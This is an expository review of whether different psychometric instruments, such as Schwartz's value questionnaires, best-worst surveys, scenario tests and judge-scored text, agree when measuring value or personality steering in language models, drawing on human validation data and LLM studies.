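# Do different value instruments agree on whether a language model has been steered?

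## Steering targets and the instruments that score them

Developers and researchers often want to steer a large language model, which means pushing the text it generates toward a particular value, an ideology or the outlook of one country. That value, ideology or outlook is called the steered target. To see whether the steering worked, they usually give the model the same test before and after.

A researcher might tell a model to answer as a person who greatly values benevolence, then give it a questionnaire that asks respondents to rate from 1 to 6 how much they resemble various people. If the benevolence score rises from 4.5 to 5.6, the model now answers that questionnaire differently. But the instruction and the questionnaire both consist of sentences about caring for others, and the model could match one to the other without giving different advice to a user with an ailing parent. A second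 test, with different wording and a different way of answering, would help show whether the change extends beyond this matching. Few studies have given several such tests to the same steered model.

### Ways to steer a model

The cheapest way is to write an instruction. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, put a line such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" before each task, and follow it with a definition of the value. The model itself stays as it was: delete the instruction and the effect goes too. The obvious worry is that the instruction may share its wording with the test. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, took their instructions from a different value test than the one they used for scoring, so that the model would not simply meet its own instruction again as a question. (The donor was a best-worst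 survey, a format described below, which would make that survey a poor choice for scoring the same models.)

A steering vector works inside the model. At each position in a text the model holds a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises the list layer by layer. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, gathered 26,334 real user queries that touched on values and had models answer them. A second model sorted the answers into those that expressed a given value and those that did not. The researchers averaged the activations over each pile and subtracted one average from the other, which leaves a direction, v. To steer, they add a multiple of v to the activations a at one chosen layer, at every position in the text:

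a′ = a + αv

The number α sets the steering strength. Each value has two vectors, one built from answers the model gave without any value instruction and one from answers it gave with such an instruction.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing of models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe it as further training on a smaller set of human-annotated examples or on people's judgements of the model's answers. The change lasts across conversations without a reminder. Someone must choose the target before training begins, which Han and colleagues say makes training on preferences awkward when users want different things.

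### Ten values on a circle

Many of these studies take their targets from the theory of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. It sorts human values into ten kinds by the goal each one serves: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Four of these recur here, and Schwartz defines them in *Basic Human Values*. Benevolence is concern for the welfare of people one deals with often, while universalism covers tolerance and protection for all people and for nature. Security means safety, harmony and stability, both in society and in one's own life. Power means status, and control over people and resources. Benevolence and universalism are easy to confuse when writing a prompt. By these definitions, an instruction to care about everyone targets universalism.

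The ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, so one action can serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict, since a person bent on success or dominance will tend to neglect others who need help. Benevolence sits next to universalism and across from power and achievement. The order in the other direction from benevolence is tradition and conformity, then security, then power. Schwartz cites samples from 67 nations in which people's answers fell into roughly this arrangement.

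Schwartz predicts that if an outside variable correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the other values will fall steadily in both directions around the circle. Applied to steering a model, this means a push toward benevolence should raise universalism somewhat and lower power, with security in between. If security rose as much as benevolence, that would be a warning sign. This prediction assumes that a model's answers follow the human circle, which they may not. When Rozen and colleagues gave six models a value questionnaire with plain instructions, the answers did not resemble those of a human population. Adding an instruction to answer as someone who stresses a given value brought the correlations among values close to Schwartz's circle.

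### Portraits and named values

Here, an instrument is a fixed set of items with a response format and a scoring rule. Schwartz designed two families of questionnaires to measure his ten values.

In the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), respondents read short descriptions of people and mark how much each person is like them, on six labels from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One benevolence portrait describes somebody who finds it important to look after those close to them. The researcher converts the labels to numbers and averages the scores of the portraits for each value. No item mentions values as a topic. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, has respondents compare the portrait with themselves, rather than themselves with the portrait, because people who start from themselves may think of many traits that the portrait lacks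 and miss the likeness in what they value. The PVQ assumes that people can recognise their own values in someone else even if they have never put those values into words. With a language model, it is unclear what the portrait is compared with. An instruction like the benevolence prompt supplies a character for the comparison, which may partly explain why such prompts move PVQ scores.

The Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) is older and more abstract. It lists values by name with a gloss in brackets, such as the universalism item "equality", which is glossed as the same opportunities for all. Respondents first pick out their most and least important values as anchors, then rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). The score for a value is again the average of its items. This format assumes that respondents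 hold articulate, abstract values and can report them, and people with little schooling found it hard. A model has no such trouble with abstract words and is more likely to respond to them too readily, since a power prompt and the SVS item "social power" share a word.

What an instrument measures depends on its scoring rule as well as its items. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) used the SVS to check that models had taken on cultural personas, and sorted the 57 items into seven cultural orientations instead of ten personal values. "Social order" counts toward security in the ten-value key, but toward embeddedness in the seven-orientation key, along with obedience and religious devotion. The same answers can therefore show a rise in security under one key and in embeddedness under the other.

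*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares the SVS with three versions of the PVQ. Reliability in the table below is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when the items for one value rise and fall together across respondents. The last column gives the share of human samples in which the answers separated all ten values.

| Instrument | Items | Form of an item | Average reliability | Samples separating all ten values |
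|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 57 | Named value with a gloss | 0.61 | 30% |
| PVQ-21 | 21 | Two-sentence portrait | 0.57 | 79% |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | Two-sentence portrait | 0.64 | 44% |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | One-sentence portrait | 0.77 | 80% |

The PVQ-21's 79% is partly due to its samples, which came from the European Social Survey. Each had more than a thousand respondents, and the countries were fairly developed, both of which Schwartz notes help values to separate. The PVQ-RR, the revised version, splits the circle into 19 narrower values with three items each, which researchers can recombine into the original ten. The reliabilities are around 0.6, so if models answer as unevenly as people do, two of these instruments could disagree about a single value through noise alone.

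### Best-worst choices

Rating scales let respondents call every value important, and most people nearly do. Best-worst surveys prevent this by making respondents choose between values. In *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, Lee, Soutar and Louviere showed people eleven small sets of values and asked them to mark the most and least important in each. One set included being helpful, honest and forgiving (benevolence), protecting the environment (universalism), national security and social order (security), and two other items. A value's score is based on how often the respondent marked it most important minus how often they marked it least important.

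A later version by Lee, Sneddon and colleagues (2019), in *Testing and extending Schwartz refined value theory using a best-worst scaling approach*, covers the 19 narrower values. According to *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, it has 21 sets of five items, and each item appears in five sets and appears with every other item exactly once.

The best-worst format is based on the assumption that only the relative importance of values matters. If a benevolence prompt increased a model's endorsement of every value equally, the model's PVQ and SVS ratings would all rise, but its best-worst scores would stay the same.

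### Situations and free text

In a scenario measure, the model reads about a situation and chooses, rates or writes something, and the researcher infers a value from the response instead of asking about values directly. In an invented example, a nurse can stay late with a frightened patient or leave on time to study for a promotion exam, and the model must say what she should do. Staying counts toward benevolence and leaving toward achievement.

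Response formats vary a good deal. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) offers two defensible courses of action and scores the share of choices that fall on one side. Its two dimensions come from the Inglehart–Welzel map of national cultures, and the paper cautions that a position on one of Schwartz's values has no direct equivalent on that map. *Value Portrait* (2025) pairs real queries, from chatbot users and from people seeking advice, with replies, and the respondent rates how similar each reply is to their own thinking. Free-text tests need a judge, usually another model. The judge in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) rates an answer from 1 to 6 on each of 19 values, counting only what the text recommends and the reasoning behind it. Without such a rule, a model told to value benevolence could score well by using the word.

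These instruments all depend on the link between an answer and a value, which is weaker than it looks. Schwartz gives the example of a survey item on protecting freedom of speech. A tolerant person may choose it, but so may an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government. For *Value Portrait*, crowdworkers reported their own values and rated how close replies were to their own thinking. A reply received a value tag when people who held that value tended to rate it as close. Under this method, only 5% of the items in ValueNet and 10% of those in FULCRA, two older datasets, matched their existing labels. These low figures suggest that a label that seems plausible to an annotator or a judge model is poor evidence of what an answer reveals.

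A scenario and a questionnaire might also disagree simply because only the scenario supplies a context. Schwartz designed his questionnaires to avoid any particular context, and *Value Faces* (2026) contrasts this with values that a particular relationship brings out. A person can rank security low in general and still put it first when a child is crossing the road.

### Shifts, centred scores and agreement

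The shift is the steered model's score minus the unsteered model's score on the same instrument. In the opening case it was 5.6 − 4.5 = 1.1 for benevolence. A shift on any value other than the steered one is an off-target shift.

Raw shifts on rating scales can mislead because some respondents rate everything higher than others do. The usual remedy is to centre the scores. According to *AI and My Values* (2026), a centred PVQ-RR score is the mean of a value's items minus the respondent's mean over all 57 items. If the model in the opening case averaged 4.0 over the whole questionnaire before steering and 5.3 afterwards, its centred benevolence score fell from 0.5 to 0.3. Its raw benevolence score rose by more than a point, but its average rating rose even more.

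Researchers also centre scores because behaviour depends on how important a value is relative to others. *Using Personal Values to Understand the Motivational Basis of Amity Goal Orientation* gives the example of an employee whose boss makes an unreasonable request. Complying serves conformity and security, refusing serves self-direction, and what the employee does depends on which matters more. However, Lee, Soutar and Louviere cite the objection that centring may remove true differences along with rating habits. Centring also slightly shifts the scores of values that steering did not target. Six of the 57 PVQ-RR items measure benevolence. If steering raises each of them by one point and leaves the others unchanged, the overall mean rises by 6/57, or about 0.1. The centred score of every other value, such as power, then falls by about 0.1 even though its raw score is the same.

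Convergent validity is agreement between different instruments meant to measure the same thing. Discriminant validity is low agreement between measures of different things, so benevolence scores should not closely track security scores. In human studies, psychologists assess both using correlations across many respondents, arranged in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A single steered model gives only one pair of measurements per instrument, before and after steering. Agreement then means that the shifts are in the same direction, and computing a correlation requires steering a set of models or steering toward a set of targets.

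Method variance, the part of a score that comes from the format of the test, reduces agreement between instruments. The classic human example is a respondent who rates everything highly. Language models have other biases as well. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 picked the same answer position up to 92% of the time, and the bias went away only when the experimenters averaged over all 32 arrangements of the prompt. A model with that bias could seem to favour benevolence just because the benevolent option came first.

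### Three verdicts that can come apart

The most basic question on which two instruments can disagree is whether the target value moved at all. An instrument can show a rise only if the unsteered model scores below its maximum. A model that already rates every benevolence portrait at 6, the top of the scale, cannot show a rise on the PVQ however well the steering works, though a best-worst survey or a hard dilemma might still show one.

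A stricter test compares the target with the other values. The researcher has to score all ten values, using centred ratings or forced choices, and can use the circle to roughly predict how the other values will shift. Steering can pass the basic test but fail this one, as it did in the opening case once the scores were centred.

The last verdict is whether a prompt, a vector or fine-tuning steers best. We can't compare the sizes of shifts across instruments, because a point on a six-point scale can't be converted into a judge's rating or a share of choices, but we can compare the order in which each instrument ranks the methods. Rankings may well be more stable than scores. Didenko and colleagues found that models kept much the same rank order across roles, topics, languages and sampling temperatures, even where absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. However, they ranked models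 rather than steering methods, and all their items were choices between two options. Switching from ratings to free text is a much larger change than the ones they tested.

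## How well value instruments agree in people

Two value questionnaires can give conflicting results for a person as well as for a model, and this is not usually taken to mean that the person has no values. Knowing how closely the same instruments agree in people therefore helps in interpreting a conflict over a steered model. Psychologists have compared the SVS with the PVQ, and ratings with best-worst choices. Their figures describe differences between people, so they are a better guide to comparisons across many steered models than to a single shift in one model.

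### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

The standard design for such comparisons comes from Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Measuring one trait with one test can't show how much of the variation in scores comes from the method, so they proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and correlating every score with every other. The table below shows part of their example, which uses invented numbers.

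| | Trait A, method 1 | Trait B, method 1 | Trait A, method 2 | Trait B, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait A, method 1 | (0.89) | | | |
| Trait B, method 1 | 0.51 | (0.89) | | |
| Trait A, method 2 | 0.57 | 0.22 | (0.93) | |
| Trait B, method 2 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.68 | (0.94) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well a measure agrees with a near-copy of itself, such as a second sitting of the same test. They form the reliability diagonal. The two 0.57s, which form what Campbell and Fiske call the validity diagonal, are correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait.

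The other entries are correlations between trait A and trait B. They are 0.51 when both traits are measured with method 1, 0.68 when both are measured with method 2, and only 0.22 when each is measured with a different method. The traits are the same in each case and the reliabilities are similar, so the extra correlation must be method variance, which comes from measuring both traits with the same method.

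Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. The first, for convergent validity, is that same-trait correlations should be well above zero. The other three concern discriminant validity. A same-trait correlation should be higher than that trait's correlations with other traits scored by the other method, as 0.57 is higher than 0.22. It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits that share a method, which is true for method 1 (0.51) but not method 2 (0.68). Finally, the pattern of relations among the traits (for Schwartz's values, the circle) should be the same whichever methods the researcher uses.

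Real data met these requirements poorly. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as scored by a word-association test. The best personality data Campbell and Fiske could find came from 124 first-year students of clinical psychology, who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. Self-rated assertiveness correlated 0.46 with teammates' ratings of assertiveness and slightly more, 0.48, with their ratings of talkativeness.

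Campbell and Fiske suggest several explanations for why two methods might not agree. Perhaps neither test works, one of them measures a different trait, or the trait is not a single thing and each test draws out a separate habit. The last explanation is worth taking seriously for language models, because a benevolence prompt might change how a model fills in questionnaires and how it gives advice without a common cause behind the two changes.

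Campbell and Fiske also warn that correlations shrink when respondents differ little from one another. If a researcher compares two instruments on a few models that all rate benevolence near the top, the correlation may be low even if both instruments are sound.

### Named values against portraits

In *Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values*, Schwartz, Melech and colleagues (2001) tested the PVQ on 3,210 people in South Africa, 5,867 in Italy, 840 in Uganda and 200 Israeli students. They used the Israeli students to compare the PVQ with the SVS.

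The first two columns of figures below come from the cross-method part of a correlation matrix that Schwartz later published for Israeli students. The second column gives the highest of the 18 correlations between a value on one instrument and a different value on the other. The last column is calculated from the reliabilities Schwartz reports, using a formula explained later. The correlations control for each student's average rating on each instrument, so they reflect the student's priorities rather than a tendency to rate all values highly.

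| Value | Same value, SVS with PVQ | Closest different value | Limit set by reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 0.70 | 0.49 (hedonism) | 0.74 |
| Security | 0.67 | 0.32 (conformity) | 0.67 |
| Self-direction | 0.63 | 0.38 (stimulation) | 0.49 |
| Power | 0.60 | 0.42 (achievement) | 0.57 |
| Benevolence | 0.55 | 0.20 (universalism) | 0.64 |
| Universalism | 0.55 | 0.25 (self-direction) | 0.59 |
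| Achievement | 0.53 | 0.42 (power) | 0.63 |
| Tradition | 0.50 | 0.27 (conformity) | 0.44 |
| Hedonism | 0.50 | 0.49 (stimulation) | 0.77 |
| Conformity | 0.44 | 0.32 (security) | 0.55 |

Correlations between the two instruments' scores for the same value average 0.57. Each is higher than all 18 correlations between that value on one instrument and a different value on the other, though for hedonism the margin is only 0.01. The highest of the 18 always involves a neighbouring value on the circle, as the theory predicts.

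The correlations of benevolence with security and power are also useful for steering toward benevolence. Benevolence on the PVQ correlates 0.16 with security on the SVS, and security on the PVQ correlates 0.07 with benevolence on the SVS, so people who value benevolence highly value security hardly more than others do. The corresponding correlations between benevolence and power are −0.40 and −0.18, which is consistent with their opposition on the circle.

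It is harder to tell whether the values also meet the requirement about shared methods, because Schwartz left the same-method correlations out of the published table. He does report that the method of measurement had a minor influence on responses. The requirement is also hard to apply to these values. The theory predicts that power and achievement go together, so a high correlation between them on one questionnaire could reflect that relationship or the questionnaire's format. The cross-method results do seem to hold in other samples. Data from 321 German students who took the 40-item PVQ gave virtually the same findings, and so did data from students in eastern Ukraine.

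The two instruments agree far better about groups than about individuals. When Schwartz correlated the Israeli students' ten average scores on the SVS with their ten averages on the PVQ, he got 0.95. For the German students, the correlation was 0.99. For two Italian samples it was 0.83, even though different people took the two instruments a year apart. Averaging cancels much of the noise in individual answers. Also, most groups put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, and any reasonable instrument will detect that.

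For studies of models, this means that a high correlation between one model's ten scores on two instruments is weak evidence that the instruments agree. A correlation of 0.9 would be unremarkable, and it would not show whether the instruments agree on which of two models is more benevolent, which is closer to what a test of steering needs. Two instruments can also correlate highly and still differ considerably on single values. For example, achievement ranked third of ten in the Israeli students' average SVS scores and sixth in their average PVQ scores.

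### The limit that unreliability sets

A correlation of 0.55 for benevolence looks mediocre, but neither questionnaire is reliable enough for it to have been much higher. Suppose each score consists of a stable part and a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation among people that comes from the stable part. If the errors on one questionnaire are unrelated to those on the other, they add variation to both sets of scores without adding anything the two have in common, so the correlation falls:

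observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

The true correlation can be at most 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For benevolence, Schwartz reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.61 on the PVQ and 0.67 on the SVS, which gives a limit of 0.64. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.55 by 0.64 gives 0.86, an estimate of how strongly the two benevolence scores would correlate without random error. On this estimate, random error accounts for most of the disagreement between the two scores.

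The limits are only as accurate as the reliabilities used to calculate them. In the table, the correlations for power, tradition and self-direction are above their limits, which could not happen if alpha measured reliability exactly. Alpha is higher when answers to the items rise and fall together, but Schwartz deliberately chose items that cover different parts of a value. The power items, for instance, cover both wealth and authority. Someone who wants wealth but not authority will give the same uneven answers every time, and that unevenness lowers alpha as if it were noise.

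Repeating the test avoids this problem. When Israeli students retook the PVQ after two weeks, their two benevolence scores correlated at 0.82. For German students, retested after six weeks, the correlation was only 0.62. Using 0.82 instead of 0.61 raises the limit for benevolence to 0.74. The observed 0.55 is about three quarters of that limit, so more of the disagreement would be real.

Conformity has the lowest raw agreement, but hedonism is more informative because its scales are among the most reliable in the study, at 0.79 and 0.76. With those reliabilities, the two scales could have correlated at up to 0.77, but they correlated at only 0.50. They must therefore differ in content, and their correlations with stimulation suggest how. Hedonism on the SVS correlates 0.49 with stimulation on the PVQ, while hedonism on the PVQ correlates only 0.18 with stimulation on the SVS. Perhaps people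 who want excitement are drawn to "enjoying life", one of the SVS items, but not to a portrait of somebody seeking pleasure.

Unreliability can also make two values look more distinct than they are. Achievement on the PVQ correlates only 0.42 with power on the SVS, but measurement error limits the correlation for that pair to 0.58, so the estimate without noise is 0.72. *Testing the discriminant validity of Schwartz' Portrait Value Questionnaire items* (Beierlein, Davidov and colleagues, 2012) discusses the same problem. Factor analyses, which estimate the correlations between underlying traits after allowing for measurement error, had found three pairs of values with excessively high correlations on some of the instruments. If a steering study reports a clean separation between neighbouring values on short, noisy scales, the separation may be partly due to noise.

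### Ratings against best-worst choices

The SVS and PVQ are both rating scales. In *The best-worst scaling approach*, Lee, Soutar and Louviere (2008) offered their best-worst survey as an alternative to the SVS. Across several samples, the survey reproduced the circle of values, its scores related to behaviour as predicted, and people finished it faster than the SVS.

In a conference paper, Lee, Soutar and Louviere compared the two formats by randomly assigning 202 people from an online panel in Western Australia to the SVS and 404 to the best-worst survey. Nobody took both, so there is no correlation across people to compare with the 0.55 for benevolence. However, the ten SVS means correlate 0.94 with the ten best-worst means, and benevolence came first and power last on both. The SVS hardly discriminated between values in the middle of the list, where universalism, security, self-direction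 and conformity all averaged 4.36. On the best-worst survey, where scores run from −1 to 1, self-direction averaged 0.18 and security 0.06.

The formats differed more in how the values related to one another. Lee, Soutar and Louviere mapped each set of scores and compared the order of values around the map with the order in Schwartz's theory. The rank correlation was 0.99 for the best-worst scores and 0.73 for the SVS. Achievement and security were on the wrong side of the SVS map, close to benevolence. The researchers used uncorrected SVS ratings for this map, as Schwartz recommends, so the comparison includes any distortion from people's rating habits.

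A second analysis shows how large that distortion can be. The respondents also reported how often they engaged in 20 behaviours, two for each value, which gave 200 correlations between values and behaviours. With raw SVS ratings, 111 correlations were statistically significant, but 86 of them linked a value to a behaviour that belonged to a different value. When the researchers controlled for each person's average rating and average behaviour score, these mismatches fell to 20. The best-worst survey produced 28 without any correction. Correcting the ratings therefore removes most of the apparent advantage of forced choice over rating, and a steering study that compares raw ratings with best-worst scores will tend to overstate how much the two formats disagree.

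Similar averages do not guarantee similar conclusions about behaviour. In *Schwartz Values Clusters and Tourists' Activities*, Lee, Soutar and colleagues again gave the SVS to 202 people and the best-worst survey to 198 others. They sorted each sample into four groups by values, and the two sets of groups matched well. They then tested whether the groups planned their holidays around different activities. Of 35 activities, 12 differed significantly between the SVS groups and 11 between the best-worst groups, but the paper lists only five on which both surveys gave significant and similar results. With about 200 people per survey, chance could explain much of the mismatch.

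Lee, Sneddon and colleagues tested the later survey, which covers the 19 narrower values, more directly in three studies of 784, 439 and 383 people. In the last study, they compared the best-worst scores with the revised PVQ and with behaviours that express each value. They concluded that the 19 values had convergent and discriminant validity, and that best-worst answers were stable when people repeated the survey. This is encouraging for using best-worst choices to check the PVQ, because the two formats have less in common than the PVQ and SVS do.

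### Why human instruments disagree

Turning an abstract value into a portrait adds content, though sometimes only a little. Schwartz wrote some portraits by paraphrasing SVS items, so "protecting the environment" became a person who believes people should care for nature. The SVS items for achievement are "successful", "capable", "ambitious" and "influential", and most students would happily call themselves capable. But one achievement portrait describes a woman who wants to be very successful and "likes to impress other people". She sounds a little vain, which may be why achievement dropped from third place to sixth. A model that avoids sounding boastful could show the same drop.

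Ratings and choices also record different things. Researchers have to infer priorities from ratings by centring them, and *On the relative importance of personal values* points out that the instruments used to validate Schwartz's theory never had respondents compare values directly. In best-worst scoring, a score of 0 can mean that the respondent never picked the value, or that they picked it as best and as worst equally often, as Soutar (2021) explains in a presentation on the method. The score therefore doesn't distinguish indifference from inconsistency, and that difference would matter a good deal for a steered model.

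Social desirability probably explains little of the disagreement here, although people may claim values that make them look good. Schwartz cites evidence from Finland and Israel that people's tendency to present themselves favourably was unrelated to how important they rated values. A wish to look good that affected both questionnaires in the same way would also inflate the agreement between their scores.

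The same caution applies to the other features the SVS and PVQ share. Both are self-reports on rating scales, both come from Schwartz, and some of their items are near-paraphrases. Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum. Agreement between very similar tests is mostly evidence of reliability, and it becomes evidence of validity as the tests become more different. The range of 0.44 to 0.70 in the Israeli data lies some way toward the reliability end. A questionnaire and a described situation have much less in common, and the human figure for that comparison comes from the VALACT-15K dataset, covered in a later section. If the PVQ and SVS agreed at 0.5 across a set of steered models, their agreement would be about as high as it is in people. Agreement of 0.5 between the PVQ and a judge's scores for written advice would be much stronger evidence that steering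 had changed more than questionnaire answers.

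## The multitrait-multimethod test on prompted personalities

A correlation between two tests needs many respondents, and someone testing a single language model has only one. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues solved this by varying the prompt to collect 1,250 sets of answers from one model. They studied personality rather than values, but they were early in applying Campbell and Fiske's full matrix to language models. They later extended the work to 18 models, and the journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, came out in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The newest models in it are GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so it matters now mainly for its design.

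### One model as 1,250 respondents

The researchers used two questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI). Both measure the Big Five, the standard set of human personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience.

Each prompt contained, in order, one of 50 short biographies, one of five phrases introducing the item, the item itself, and one of five wordings of the answer scale. The biographies listed incidental facts, such as a liking for remodelling homes. There were 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 combinations. The researchers gave the model one item at a time and took the option with the highest probability as its answer. They used the same combinations for both questionnaires, so they could correlate the scores as if each combination were a person.

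They set two thresholds. Scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires should have an average correlation of at least 0.60. That average should also be at least 0.40 higher than the average correlation between different traits across the questionnaires. The table gives the results for 13 of the 18 models. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after training to follow instructions, and the numbers in the names are sizes in billions of parameters.

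| Model | Different traits | Same trait | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (no instruction training) | 0.29 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B (no instruction training) | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
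| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Models without instruction training failed both thresholds, and among the rest the larger ones generally did better. GPT-3.5 Turbo shows why the second threshold is needed. Its same-trait correlation was high (0.84), but its scores for different traits also rose and fell together. Some models passed only narrowly, and a summary table in the same paper gives gaps of 0.39 for Llama 2-Chat 70B and 0.38 for GPT-4o mini, which would both fail.

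A correlation of 0.90 is far above the average of 0.57 between the SVS and PVQ in Israeli students, but answer wording could have inflated it, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o has a more coherent personality than a student. Each combination used the same answer wording on both questionnaires. If one wording led the model to agree with more statements on both, the scores would correlate for that reason alone. The different-trait correlations of around 0.4 may partly come from this, since the Big Five correlate only weakly in people. The two thresholds also leave out Campbell and Fiske's comparison with different traits on the same questionnaire, where shared method variance would be easiest to see. The effective sample is smaller than 1,250, because the same 50 biographies were used 25 times each. Serapio-García and colleagues thought this variation too repetitive for a conventional factor analysis.

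### Setting the level of a trait

The same researchers then steered the models using 104 adjectives in opposed pairs, such as "silent" and "talkative". They added qualifiers to make nine levels, from "extremely silent" through "a bit talkative" to "extremely talkative". They inserted the qualified adjectives into the 50 biographies, one trait at a time, which gave 2,250 runs per model (5 traits × 9 levels × 50 biographies).

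Questionnaire scores followed the prompts closely. In eleven of the twelve steered models, the rank correlation between prompted level and IPIP-NEO score averaged at least 0.80. GPT-4o's median extraversion rose from 1.02 at the lowest level to 4.90 at the highest, on a scale from 1 to 5. Rank correlation depends on the order of scores, so it can be high even when they change little. Mistral 7B Instruct had a rank correlation of 0.80 for extraversion, but its median rose only from 2.32 to 3.10.

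The off-target shifts were mostly small. In one version of Flan-PaLM, median openness stayed near 3 while the prompts changed the other four traits, though conscientiousness and neuroticism shifted more when they were not the target. Steering all five traits at once was harder. The average distance between GPT-4o's scores at the lowest and highest prompted levels fell from about 3.5 points with one trait to 2.5 with all five.

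This is somewhat circular, because the researchers matched their adjectives to the 30 narrower traits that the IPIP-NEO measures. They knew that validating questionnaires against other questionnaires was a weakness, so they also tested the models' writing. The largest model in each of four families wrote social media updates from the same 2,250 descriptions, and Apply Magic Sauce, a tool that estimates personality from text, scored them. The questionnaire and text scores had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.38 for people.

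This is better evidence than a second questionnaire, but the prompt also told the model that each update must "reflect the person's character and description". At the lowest level of agreeableness, one sample from Flan-PaLM 540B mostly repeats the sentence "I hate people". The model could clearly perform the trait on request, but this doesn't show whether the same persona would give a user colder advice. The 0.67 also has a statistical problem, discussed below.

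### Self-report and behaviour in 25 models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, instead treated each unsteered model as one respondent. The 25 models came from 17 developers and included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Earlier studies had found that questionnaire answers predict models' behaviour poorly. This may be because human traits don't suit models, so Contreras wrote 300 new items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers or declining ambiguous requests. Every model answered every item 30 times. A factor analysis of the 240 items in rating format produced the five traits in the table below, each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93.

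Contreras first compared these five traits with the Big Five in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The largest of the 25 correlations was 0.53, between boldness and extraversion, followed by −0.47, between responsiveness and extraversion. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The new traits therefore don't appear to duplicate the Big Five, although 25 models are too few to rule out moderate overlap.

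The more important comparison was with behaviour. Each of the 25 models answered 20 ordinary user requests five times, giving 2,500 answers. A panel of 151 people gave 906 ratings of 300 of these answers. Three judge models rated the full set, except that no judge rated answers from its own developer's models. The first three columns of figures show correlations across the 25 models for the same trait. The last column shows the reliability of the human ratings after they were averaged for each model.

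| Trait | Self-report with humans | Self-report with judges | Humans with judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

People and judge models agreed moderately well about how the models behave, but the models' self-reports agreed with neither (average agreement 0.09, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Guardedness is the clearest failure because its human ratings were the most reliable, so noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

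Verbosity did better, with a correlation of 0.40 that rises to 0.71 after correcting for unreliability. However, the interval around the uncorrected correlation includes zero, and self-reported verbosity correlated only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote.

For responsiveness, self-report correlated 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. If Contreras had used only judge models, the questionnaire would have looked valid for that trait, and a steering study that relies on a judge model could be misled in the same way. The difference between the correlations is significant (p = 0.04), but only as a single test, without correction for multiple comparisons.

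The study also had 60 scenario items, in which the model chose one of four responses to a described request. Scores on these items had an average correlation of −0.07 with scores on the rated statements meant to cover the same tendencies. Here, changing the format was enough to reorder the models, even without human raters or free text.

These results don't contradict the 0.67 from the social media updates. That figure comes from runs in which a prompt had set the trait anywhere from extremely low to extremely high, whereas Contreras compared models in their default state, which differ much less. The results also don't show that steering leaves behaviour unchanged, because Contreras didn't steer any models.

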